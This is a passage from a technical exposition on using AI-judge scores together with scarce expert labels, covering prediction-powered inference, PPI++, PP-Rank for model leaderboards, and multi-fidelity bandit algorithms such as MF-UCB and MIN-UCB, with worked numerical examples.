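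A bias that the experts share with the proxy is more serious. If both overrate padded plans by 0.15, the paired items show a gap of zero and a high correlation, so the audit does not detect the judge's bias. The laboratory can discover the error only by comparing the grades with something more reliable, such as the results of carrying out some of the plans.

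## Correcting a proxy average with a small gold sample

Suppose the laboratory trusts its experts and wants to know the average grade they would give the policy's plans. It has grades and judge scores for 100 plans, and judge scores alone for 10,000 others. The average judge score is biased, and the average of 100 grades is noisy. It can combine the grades and scores into an unbiased estimate that is less noisy than one from the grades alone.

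### The corrected average

As before, $G$ is a plan's grade and $S$ its judge score. Let $\bar G_n$ and $\bar S_n$ be the averages over the $n$ paired items, and $\bar S_N$ the judge's average over the $N$ further items. The starting point is $\bar G_n$, which is unbiased but depends on which plans the experts happened to receive. The judge's scores help to show whether that sample was a lucky one. If $\bar S_n$ is higher than $\bar S_N$, the experts probably received better plans than usual, so the laboratory should lower its estimate. It does this by subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the difference:

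$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar G_n - \lambda\,(\bar S_n - \bar S_N).$$

Suppose the grades average 5.10 and individual grades have a standard deviation of 1. The judge's scores average 5.40 on the same plans and 5.30 on the other 10,000, a difference of 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the estimate is $5.10 - 0.8 \times 0.10 = 5.02$. Any constant bias in the judge's scores cancels out of the difference.

If the paired items and the further items are random draws from the same distribution, then $\bar S_n$ and $\bar S_N$ have the same expected value $\mu_S$. Writing $\mu$ for the true average grade,

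$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_\lambda] = \mu - \lambda(\mu_S - \mu_S) = \mu.$$

The estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ the laboratory fixes in advance and for any judge, including one that scores at random, although a bad judge can make it noisier.

The estimate depends on the two sets of items coming from the same distribution. In the earlier padding example, the judge's average bias rose from 0.03 to 0.24 during training. With $\lambda = 1$, grades from the start of training would remove only 0.03 of the bias, so the estimate for the current plans would be 0.21 too high.

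*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states two more assumptions, that the predictor is independent of the data used for the estimate and that its inputs are available for every item. Independence fails if the laboratory trains its judge on the same 100 grades. In the extreme case, the judge memorizes the grades and its errors on the paired items are zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is then the judge's average on the other plans, with its bias uncorrected.

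### The best weight and the effective sample size

The two sets of items are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-\lambda S)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N}.$$

Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of grades and scores, and $\rho$ their correlation. Expanding the first term gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma\sigma_S}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_S^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right).$$

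This is a quadratic in $\lambda$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N}.$$

The factor $\rho\sigma/\sigma_S$ is the slope of the line that best predicts a plan's grade from its score. The factor $N/(n+N)$ reduces the weight because $\bar S_N$ is itself a little noisy. Putting $\lambda^*$ back into the variance gives

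$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

With $n = 100$, $N = 10{,}000$, $\rho = 0.8$ and equal standard deviations, $\lambda^*$ is 0.79 and the bracket is 0.366. The standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.061. The *effective sample size*, the number of gold labels that would give this precision without the proxy, is $100/0.366$, or about 273. Here it is for other correlations and numbers of proxy labels, always with 100 gold labels:

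| Further proxy labels | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 114 | 147 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 129 | 239 | 557 |
| 10,000 | 133 | 273 | 940 |
| No limit | 133 | 278 | 1,026 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed $n/(1-\rho^2)$, the value in the last row of the table, however many judge scores are collected. The scores can only remove the variation in grades that they predict. The rest, a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, appears only in the grades, and the laboratory has only 100 of those. Going from 10,000 scores to a million would increase the effective sample size by about five grades, whereas using a judge with a correlation of 0.95 would increase it by several hundred. The same limit applies to the gradients used in training, and Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get past it by accepting some bias.

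### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the version with $\lambda = 1$, which rearranges to

$$\hat\mu_1 = \bar S_N + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (G_i - S_i).$$

This estimate is the judge's average score over many items, plus the average of the gold score minus the judge's score on a few gold-labeled items. The same framework gives valid confidence intervals for means, quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about how the judge works.

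However, setting $\lambda$ to 1 can make the estimate noisier than using the grades alone. With equal standard deviations and unlimited scores, its variance is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the grades-only estimate, so it is noisier whenever the correlation is below 0.5. Even a judge that correlates well with the experts can add noise if it uses a wider scale. If the correlation is 0.8 but the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between grade and score has a variance of $1 + 4 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8$, nearly twice that of a grade. Halving $\lambda^*$ to about 0.4 corrects for the wider scale and brings the effective sample size back to 273.

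Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore estimate the best $\lambda$ from the data, a step they call power tuning. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the grades. They also make the method practical for more complicated quantities. For example, to fit a logistic regression, the original procedure had to test every candidate value of the coefficients, while PPI++ minimizes a single corrected loss function and puts error bars around the result.

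In one of their simulations, the target is the mean of a standard normal variable, and each prediction is the true value plus independent noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction errors vary as much as the outcomes, so $\lambda = 1$ is no better than using the gold labels alone. The best weight is about 0.5, which halves the variance. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, $\lambda = 1$ makes the variance about four times as large as with gold labels alone, while the best weight, about 0.2, still reduces it by a fifth. The intervals in the simulation followed this pattern, and those with a tuned weight were essentially never wider than the narrower of the intervals from $\lambda = 1$ and from gold labels alone.

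The estimator is much older than its name. It is a control variate, a technique familiar from simulation. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also points out its equivalents in survey statistics, where researchers have a few interviews and some background data on everyone. The version with $\lambda = 1$ is called the difference estimator there, and PPI++ for a mean is the generalized regression estimator, which dates from 1976. The new part is that a black-box model supplies the background data.

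In causal inference and the study of missing data, the corresponding method is *doubly robust* estimation. It combines a model that predicts the outcome with a model of which items receive a label, and with enough data it gives the right answer if either model is right. A laboratory that picks plans at random for grading knows every plan's chance of receiving a grade, so with enough data its estimate is right even if the judge is wrong. As Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show, the doubly robust estimate of a mean is the corrected average with $\lambda = N/(n+N)$. This value equals $\lambda^*$ when each score is its plan's true expected grade, because the slope $\rho\sigma/\sigma_S$ is then 1. A bandit algorithm can use the same correction in each arm's index.

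### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the gold labels

People often want AI judges most for evaluating new models, which may be better than the judge. Without correction, the judge can then rank models backwards. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two possible answers, when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its answers serve as the answer key. A model that gets those 80 and 5 more right disagrees with the key only on those 5, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the 80 and 10 more right scores only 90.

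Correcting with gold labels removes this bias, but the saving in labels is limited. Let $q$ be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct, and $v$ the share on which the judge's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" matches the gold label. Dorner and colleagues prove that if $\tfrac12 \le v \le q$, then $\rho^2 \le \tfrac12$. The effective sample size is then at most $2n$, so the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed. They also prove that with randomly sampled labels of this kind, no unbiased estimator that treats the scores as a black box has a lower variance than the corrected average with the best $\lambda$.

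A short argument explains the factor of two. There are four ways to guess the gold label from the judge's verdict: believe it (right with probability $v$), reverse it ($1-v$), always guess "correct" ($q$), or always guess "incorrect" ($1-q$). Since $v$ is between $\tfrac12$ and $q$, all four are wrong at least $1-q$ of the time.

Now let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct given its verdict. The best guess is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. The variance that remains in the gold label is $p(1-p)$, the smaller of these numbers times the larger. Since the larger is at least $\tfrac12$, the remaining variance is at least half the probability that the best guess is wrong. On average, then, it is at least $(1-q)/2$. Without the judge, the variance of the gold label is $q(1-q)$. The share that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore

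$$1-\rho^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-q)/2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2q} \;\ge\; \frac12.$$

This also gives a slightly tighter limit on the effective sample size, $2qn$, and some judges reach it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, so it agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. Every answer it accepts is correct, but only half of those it rejects are wrong, so the effective sample size is $1.8n$.

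The saving therefore shrinks as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the experts pass or fail each plan, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. When the experts pass 60% of the plans, the judge's correlation with them is 0.79 and each expert grade is worth 2.7. When they pass 95%, the correlation falls to 0.50 and each grade is worth 1.3.

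A high rate of agreement between the judge and the gold labels also doesn't guarantee that fewer gold labels are needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge then agrees with the gold labels on 90.5% of answers and has no average bias, but it doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed, because its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct.

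Dorner and colleagues estimated the largest possible saving in gold labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, each gold label was worth less than two gold labels used without a judge, except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU the value was often far below two. It rose when judges reported probabilities instead of verdicts, but still didn't exceed two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. For probabilities, the proof covers only the corrected average, not every unbiased estimator. These models are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge's accuracy compares with the evaluated model's.

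The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each gold label can be worth up to four used without the judge. A judge might be this accurate if it sees a reference answer or was trained on many examples of the specific task. Sampling separately within groups of similar questions may also help, but in the paper's experiments with the strongest models, adding a judge to such sampling rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

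### Estimating the weight from few labels

The best $\lambda$ depends on the covariance between grades and scores, which the laboratory must estimate from its paired items. PPI++'s guarantee of never doing worse than the gold labels alone is asymptotic. With few labels, the error in $\lambda$ can increase the estimate's error by more than the judge's scores reduce it.

Mani and colleagues calculate this cost exactly when proxy scores are unlimited. If grades and scores are normally distributed and the laboratory uses the same labels to estimate $\lambda$ and the average, the variance is

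$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{(n-2)\rho^2-1}{n-1}\right).$$

This is lower than $\sigma^2/n$ only if $|\rho| > 1/\sqrt{n-2}$. When the correlation is zero, the best $\lambda$ is also zero, but the estimated $\lambda$ is never exactly zero, so it adds some of the judge's noise to the grades.

An alternative is *cross-fitting*. The laboratory splits its labels into two halves, uses each half to estimate the $\lambda$ it applies to the other, and averages the two results. This needs a higher correlation for normal data, $|\rho| > 1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, because each $\lambda$ rests on half as many labels. Their formulas give the following figures:

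| Gold labels | Lowest useful ρ, same labels | Lowest useful ρ, cross-fitting | Effective size at ρ = 0.8, λ known | Same labels | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 28 | 18 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 56 | 45 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 278 | 266 | 254 |

With 100 grades and a good judge, having to estimate $\lambda$ loses little of the gain from using the judge. With only ten grades, it loses more than half of that gain, and using a mediocre judge gives a worse estimate than using no judge.

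Cross-fitting stays unbiased for any distribution. When the laboratory uses the same labels to fit $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate, the estimate is generally biased, although this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The more serious problem is that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. The standard formula treats $\lambda$ as fixed and subtracts a squared term from the variance of the grades, so the estimated variance is always smaller than for the grades alone, even if the judge scores at random.

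Mani and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing small samples from a protein dataset in which AlphaFold's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the same-sample intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the gold labels alone or from cross-fitting. The cross-fitted estimate became more accurate than the gold average only at about 20 labels, compared with 8 under the rule for normal data. The rule is therefore only a rough guide for other kinds of data.

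A laboratory with few labels needs some outside knowledge about its judge. For pass/fail labels, Mani and colleagues show how to compare the methods in advance from plausible ranges for three numbers: how often the judge passes an answer, how often its passes are right, and how often its fails are right. In their example, PPI++ is best across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method is best across the whole range with only 20. The laboratory could also reuse a $\lambda$ from an earlier batch of grades. Because that $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the new grades, the estimate stays unbiased, and an outdated value only makes it noisier.

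### Ranking language models when the comparisons are not random

Leaderboards for language models need many human comparisons. On Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers to a prompt, the first-placed model on the mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could plausibly have held any rank from 1 to 29. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* and propose PP-Rank, a method that adds the verdicts of AI judges.

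PPI++ doesn't fit this problem directly because platforms choose which models to compare using earlier results. They may, for instance, concentrate on the leading models. PP-Rank corrects for this by weighting each human comparison by 1 over the probability with which the platform chose that pair. If the platform shows a pair in 2% of rounds, each of its comparisons counts fifty times. For the share of prompts on which people prefer the first model of a pair, the estimate is essentially

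$$\lambda\bar S_N + \frac1n\sum_{i} w_i\,(G_i-\lambda S_i),$$

where $n$ counts all human comparisons, the sum covers those of this pair, and $w_i$ is the weight. $G_i$ is 1 if the person preferred the first model and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is the judge's prediction of $G_i$. Large weights make an estimate noisy. An accurate judge helps because it shrinks the differences that the weights multiply.

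The full method applies this correction to the equations for the models' Bradley–Terry scores, whose differences predict which model wins, using the same formula as reward models. The theory requires that the platform choose every pair with at least some minimum probability and that its selection rule stabilize over time. Under these conditions, the method gives confidence intervals that hold for all score differences at once, and from these the set of ranks each model could hold.

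Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models with answers to about 64,000 prompts. They averaged the scores of ten AI judges to get a single judge score. Each trial used 10,000 human comparisons and 30,000 further prompts with judge scores only. In 10% of rounds the platform chose a random pair of models, and in the rest it chose a pair from the five models leading at that point. Adding the judge scores reduced the mean squared error of the model scores from 0.0112 to 0.0072, so each human comparison was as informative as about 1.6 comparisons without them. The confidence intervals were 19% narrower, and the share of trials with an exactly correct ranking rose from 29% to 36%.

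A separate test measured how often each method identified the best model with statistical confidence. Human comparisons of random pairs succeeded in 38% of trials. Focusing the comparisons on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

The weighting turned out to be essential. Sargent and colleagues computed 90% confidence intervals for all 45 differences between two models' scores under four rules for choosing pairs. The table gives the coverage of the worst of the 45, meaning how often its interval contained the true difference:

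| Rule for choosing pairs | Human only, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the five leaders | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly pairs with similar scores | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule, nearly uniform | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule, favoring leaders | 88% | 17% | 88% |

PPI++ works when the choice of pairs is close to random. Otherwise it fails badly, producing narrow intervals centered on the wrong values, because the pairs the platform shows most often dominate the estimate.

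The "human" preferences in these experiments came from a reward model, since the dataset had no human comparisons. This is a fair test of the intervals, because their validity doesn't depend on who supplies the gold labels. But the gain in precision could be smaller with real users if AI judges agree more closely with a reward model than with people, for example because the judges and the reward model both prefer long answers.

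A platform can also use the added precision to spend less. In a fully simulated test with four models, priced from \$0.07 to \$40 per million tokens, Sargent and colleagues let the platform choose cheaper pairs more often as long as the estimates stayed about as precise. Costs fell by 53% when the judge predicted the true preference probabilities perfectly, by 41% when the correlation between predicted and true probabilities was 0.95, and by 14% when it was 0.71. They prove that when human preferences are noisy, a platform can't let the probability of showing a pair fall to zero and still estimate that pair's win rate at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, so it still needs some human comparisons of expensive models.

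## Bandit algorithms when the size of the gap is bounded

The purpose of estimating averages is often to choose an arm, and in a bandit problem the learner has to choose while it is still collecting data. When UCB1 runs on judge scores, its upper confidence bounds cover the judge's averages, not the gold ones. If the laboratory knows that the judge's average is never off by more than a certain amount, it can add that amount to the bounds so that they cover the gold averages too. Papers on this problem usually write $\zeta$ for this amount, which was called $b$ earlier.

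### Cheap and expensive trials of the same arm

*The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) studies learners that can try each arm at several levels of cost and accuracy. In its main example, a company wants to find the ad that attracts the most clicks when it runs for an hour. The company can also show an ad for a shorter time or to a narrower audience, which is cheaper but gives biased results, since a clickbait ad may do well at first and badly later.

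With two levels, a proxy trial of arm $a$ costs 1 and gives a noisy observation of its proxy average $\tilde\mu_a$, and a gold trial costs $c>1$ and gives a noisy observation of its gold average $\mu_a$. The learner knows both costs and knows that $|\tilde\mu_a-\mu_a|\le\zeta$ for every arm.

Suppose $\zeta = 0.1$, an expert grade costs 100 times as much as a judge score, and the laboratory has three templates:

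| Template | Judge's average | Possible gold average | Actual gold average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.55 |

Template A is worth at least 0.80, which is more than C can be worth, so the laboratory can drop C without any expert grades. The ranges for A and B overlap, so judge scores alone can't show which is better, however many the laboratory collects. In this example, the judge ranks A and B in the wrong order.

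Suppose the laboratory wants a 99% confidence interval for each average. With 2,000 judge scores per template, each judge average is accurate to within 0.04, which is enough to eliminate C. These 6,000 scores cost as much as 60 grades. Separating A from B then takes about 1,100 grades for each, so the total cost is that of about 2,260 grades.

Without the judge, a sensible learner would need 2,280 grades rather than the 3,300 required to grade all three templates equally, because C is so much worse than B that the learner would stop grading it after about 80. The judge therefore saves almost nothing. With a hundred templates like C instead of one, the gold-only learner needs 10,200 grades, while the learner with the judge uses the equivalent of 4,240. A bounded proxy is useful for discarding many bad options, but not for choosing between the best options when they are close.

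### The MF-UCB algorithm

Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, MF-UCB, computes an upper confidence bound from each level and uses the tighter one. If arm $a$ has had $n_a$ gold trials and $N_a$ proxy trials by round $t$, with averages $\hat\mu_a$ and $\hat{\tilde\mu}_a$, its index is

$$\min\left\{\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},\;\; \hat{\tilde\mu}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}+\zeta\right\}.$$

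A level with no trials gives an infinite bound. (The bonuses here are UCB1's, for rewards between 0 and 1, and the regret theorem needs slightly larger ones.) The algorithm picks the arm with the highest index, as UCB1 does, but then also has to choose a level. It makes a cheap trial as long as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}\ge\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt c},$$

and a gold trial otherwise.

The threshold limits each arm to about $2c\ln t/\zeta^2$ proxy trials before the algorithm moves on to gold. These cost as much as $2\ln t/\zeta^2$ gold trials, the number that would bring the gold bonus down to $\zeta$. Past that point, the uncertainty due to $\zeta$ matters much more than the remaining noise in the proxy average.

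This can still be a lot of judge scores. In the example, the threshold is 0.01, and over ten million trials A and B would each receive about 320,000 scores, which cost as much as 3,200 grades per template. These scores can't separate A from B. The algorithm can't rule this out in advance, because whether the judge can eliminate an arm depends on the best arm's gold average, which the learner doesn't know.

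The regret theorem measures performance in proportion to cost. A trial of arm $a$ earns its cost times $\mu_a$, whichever level the learner observes, and regret is the shortfall from spending the whole budget $W$ on the best arm. Define the *proxy shortfall* of an arm as

$$\tilde\Delta_a=\mu^*-\tilde\mu_a-\zeta,$$

which is how far the arm remains below the best one after the judge's score gets the full benefit of the doubt. If it is positive, proxy data can in principle eliminate the arm. Up to constant factors, and for a large enough budget, MF-UCB satisfies

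$$\mathbb{E}[R(W)]\lesssim \ln\frac Wc\left[\sum_{\tilde\Delta_a>2\zeta/\sqrt c}\frac{\Delta_a}{\tilde\Delta_a^2}+\sum_{\text{other inferior arms}}\frac{c}{\Delta_a}\right].$$

Ordinary UCB would incur $c/\Delta_a$ for every inferior arm. MF-UCB incurs this only for arms that the proxy can't clearly eliminate, and it eliminates the others almost entirely with proxy trials. Template C has a gold shortfall of 0.37 and a proxy shortfall of 0.22. Eliminating it takes about $165\ln t$ proxy trials or $58\ln t$ gold trials, but each proxy trial costs a hundredth as much, so the total cost is 35 times lower with proxy trials. Template A has a proxy shortfall of −0.08, so eliminating it requires gold trials.

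The lower bound shows that MF-UCB's guarantee is close to the best possible. It applies to problems with yes-or-no rewards, and to any strategy whose number of plays of inferior arms grows more slowly than every positive power of the number of trials. It matches the guarantee, up to constants, for arms that the proxy clearly eliminates and for arms with a zero or negative proxy shortfall.

The remaining arms have a positive proxy shortfall below the threshold, between 0 and 0.02 in the example. Suppose an arm's gold and proxy shortfalls are both 0.015. Proxy trials would eliminate it at a hundredth of the cost of gold trials, but MF-UCB stops using the proxy too early. Deciding when to continue with proxy trials would require a good estimate of the gold shortfall, which takes the gold trials the algorithm is meant to avoid. Kandasamy and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

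The method also works with more than two levels, such as a small judge, a large judge and an expert. An extra level can make things worse if it is barely more accurate than the one below it, so the method compares best with ordinary UCB when the bounds shrink quickly, for example by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each level. In simulations, MF-UCB had lower regret than UCB on all four test problems. On one of these, with 500 arms and three levels, it tried most of the very bad arms only at the cheaper levels. The simulations used correct values of $\zeta$, so they don't test what happens if the bound is wrong.

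### When there are too many arms to try

A laboratory tuning a continuous setting, such as the strength of a penalty, can't try every value. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to this case with an algorithm called MF-GP-UCB. It assumes that the gold and proxy values vary smoothly and follow a Gaussian process (a probability model for random functions), so a trial at one setting gives information about nearby settings.

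In one example, the task is to choose a smoothing parameter for a dataset of 3,000 points, and the proxy is performance on 300 points. The two performance curves are similar but peak at different values. Searching only near the proxy's peak could miss the true optimum, especially if the curves have several peaks and the highest one isn't the same for both. MF-GP-UCB instead explores the whole range with the proxy and uses gold trials in successively smaller regions.

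The goal is to find one good setting, so the measure is *simple regret*, which is how far the best setting tried at the gold level falls short of the optimum. Proxy trials do not directly reduce this regret. The algorithm still needs a known bound $\zeta$ that holds at every setting. Apart from this bound, the model draws the gold and proxy functions independently, so it cannot represent a proxy whose values are far from gold but closely correlated with it.

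### What a gold trial costs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, object to rewarding trials in proportion to their cost. This makes sense when an expensive trial means showing an ad for longer, but not when it means commissioning a survey about the ad. In their definition, every trial earns the arm's gold average once, whatever the level. With the cheapest level costing 1, the regret is

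$$W\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\sum_t\mu_{a_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the arm played in trial $t$. The best policy plays the best arm at the cheapest level every time.

The change matters a great deal when gold-standard feedback is expensive. One expert grade of template B costs the laboratory as much as 100 cheap trials of B, which would have earned 92 in total. The graded trial earns only 0.92, so it loses about 91 even though B is the best template, whereas it loses nothing under the 2016 definition.

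Exploration therefore adds much more regret. Suppose the learner gives each of $K$ arms $n$ gold trials and then uses the apparent winner at the cheapest level. If we treat the price of gold as a constant, exploration adds about $Kn$ to the regret and the remaining errors add about $W/\sqrt n$. The two terms balance at $n=(W/K)^{2/3}$, giving regret of order $K^{1/3}W^{2/3}$. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case, and that their algorithm achieves it up to a logarithmic factor.

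For a fixed set of arms, they also prove lower and upper bounds that grow with the logarithm of the budget. But their algorithm explores only at the gold level and uses the cheapest level only after narrowing down the arms. Its guarantee therefore matches the lower bound only if no cheaper level can distinguish any inferior arm from the best. A meets this condition, but C can be eliminated with judge scores. The lower bound accounts for this, so its term for C is about 87 times smaller than the algorithm's, ignoring constants.

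The paper makes better use of the proxy when the goal is only to identify the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$, at the lowest total cost. The lower bound is then a sum over arms of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde\Delta_a^2},\frac{c}{\Delta_a^2}\right\}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

up to a constant, where the first option is available only if the proxy shortfall is positive. (For the best arm, the shortfalls become its lead over the second-best arm.) The judge is the more efficient choice for an inferior arm if its proxy shortfall is more than $1/\sqrt c$ times its gold shortfall. At a cost ratio of 100, a tenth is enough.

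The algorithm repeatedly tests the apparent best arm and its strongest challenger, and it stops when the lower confidence bound of the first is above the upper confidence bound of the second. Wang and colleagues give two ways to choose the level. The first learns the most efficient level for each arm, which can be slow if two levels are almost equally efficient. The second tries all levels equally often until it finds one at least half as efficient as the best, then keeps using it.

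The second method's cost guarantee exceeds the lower bound by a factor equal to the total cost of all levels divided by the cost of the cheapest. If a judge costs 1 and an expert costs 100, that factor is 101. In the simulations that compare the methods, the most expensive level cost at most 1.4 times as much as the cheapest, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would perform with expert grades and AI judges. Both methods also need advance estimates of the top two arms' gold averages. A third method doesn't need these estimates, but its cost guarantee can be much larger.

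### Judge scores collected in advance

Sometimes the proxy data already exist, and the learner can collect only gold-standard feedback. For example, a company launching a product in Singapore might have sales data from the United States. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that without some knowledge of the size of the gap between proxy and gold-standard rewards, a learner can't both benefit from such data when they are accurate and do at least as well as ordinary UCB when they aren't.

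The argument again uses two worlds with identical proxy data. Suppose there are two arms, a million rounds, and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1. In the proxy data, arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by 0.1, and in the first world this is true. A learner that ignores the proxy data needs about 2,760 plays of arm 2 to establish this, but one that trusts the data might play arm 2 only 50 times, reducing its regret by about 270.

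In the second world, arm 2 is better by 0.1. Its average reward differs by 0.2 between the worlds, so each play of it contributes $0.2^2/2=0.02$ to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fifty plays contribute 1, which is too little to tell the worlds apart reliably. A standard inequality then implies that the learner has at least an 18% chance of playing arm 1 in at least half the rounds of the second world. Its expected regret there is at least 9,200, far more than the regret it avoided in the first.

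Cheung and Lyu show that if any policy's regret improves on UCB's by a power of $T$ on a problem with accurate data, its regret grows faster than $\sqrt T$ on a matching problem with misleading data. More proxy data wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the learner knows the proxy averages exactly. The result also rules out starting without a bound on the gap and learning a useful one from the gold rewards, at least if the aim is never to do worse than UCB.

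With a valid bound, their algorithm MIN-UCB can use the old data safely. It computes two upper bounds for each arm and takes the smaller:

$$\min\left\{\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{L_t}{n_a}},\;\; \frac{n_a\hat\mu_a+N_a\hat{\tilde\mu}_a}{n_a+N_a}+\sqrt{\frac{L_t}{n_a+N_a}}+\frac{N_a}{n_a+N_a}\,\zeta\right\}.$$

Here $L_t=2\ln(4Kt^3)$ sets the confidence level. The first bound uses only gold data. The second pools all the data and adds $\zeta$, weighted by the proxy's share of the data. The value of $\zeta$ can differ between arms. If the learner knows nothing about an arm's gap, $\zeta$ is infinite for that arm and MIN-UCB reduces to a version of UCB.

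Suppose template C has 10,000 old judge scores averaging 0.60 and 25 gold grades averaging 0.56. With three templates in round 1,000, the gold-only bound is $0.56+1.36=1.92$, and the pooled bound is $0.60+0.07+0.10=0.77$. The pooled bound is much tighter, but it can't fall much below 0.70 while judge scores dominate the data. A template with enough gold grades gets a tighter bound from those grades alone.

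Cheung and Lyu show that the proxy data reduce the regret from arm $a$ by about

$$N_a\,\frac{\tilde\Delta_a^2}{\Delta_a}$$

if the proxy shortfall is positive, and by nothing otherwise. (They write this in terms of a different discrepancy measure, but the two expressions are equal.) For template C, $(0.22/0.37)^2$ is 0.35, so about three judge scores do the work of one grade, up to constant factors. For template A they do nothing. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the proxy shortfall determines the possible saving, as it did for MF-UCB.

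The direction of the bias therefore matters as well as its size. If the judge underrates an inferior arm, the learner can discard it sooner. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) includes this case in its simulations of a related algorithm, LUCB-H, by lowering the inferior arms' old averages and raising the best arm's. A laboratory can't assume that an AI judge's bias will help in this way.

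In the worst case, a bound on the gap helps only if it is very tight. MIN-UCB's regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{KT},\;\left(\frac1{\sqrt{T/K+N}}+\zeta\right)T\right\},$$

ignoring logarithms, when every arm has $N$ old scores, and no policy can improve on this order. The first term is what ordinary UCB achieves. The second is smaller only if $\zeta$ is below about $\sqrt{K/T}$, which for three templates and $\zeta=0.1$ means fewer than about 300 gold rounds. With scarce gold this is a realistic number. Over longer periods the data can still help on favorable problems, such as those with many arms like C.

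When the old data are unbiased, the $\zeta$ term disappears. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) derives bounds that agree with Cheung and Lyu's, using a different proof. It also analyzes a cautious rule that plays the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. The rule's worst-case regret grows linearly in $T$, at a rate that depends on the number of past samples from the least-sampled arm, because the rule may never sample a poorly covered arm enough to show whether it is better.

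### When the stated bound is wrong

If $\zeta$ is larger than necessary, the learner wastes gold trials on arms it could have eliminated using the judge. If $\zeta$ is too small, the learner can permanently reject the best arm.

Suppose the judge gives template B an average of 0.70 instead of 0.85, while B's gold average is still 0.92. The gap is 0.22, but the laboratory assumes it is at most $\zeta=0.1$. B's index settles near 0.80, below A's gold average of 0.82, so MF-UCB will play A in nearly every round and lose 0.10 each time. A few good grades for B don't help, since the index uses the smaller of the two bounds.

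The size of the mistake limits the loss. Suppose the judge underrates the best arm by $\zeta+e$. With high probability, that arm's index never falls below $\mu^*-e$, so the learner eventually stops playing any arm that is worse than the best by more than $e$. The extra regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at most about $eT$. In the example, $e$ is 0.12 and the actual loss is 0.10 per round.

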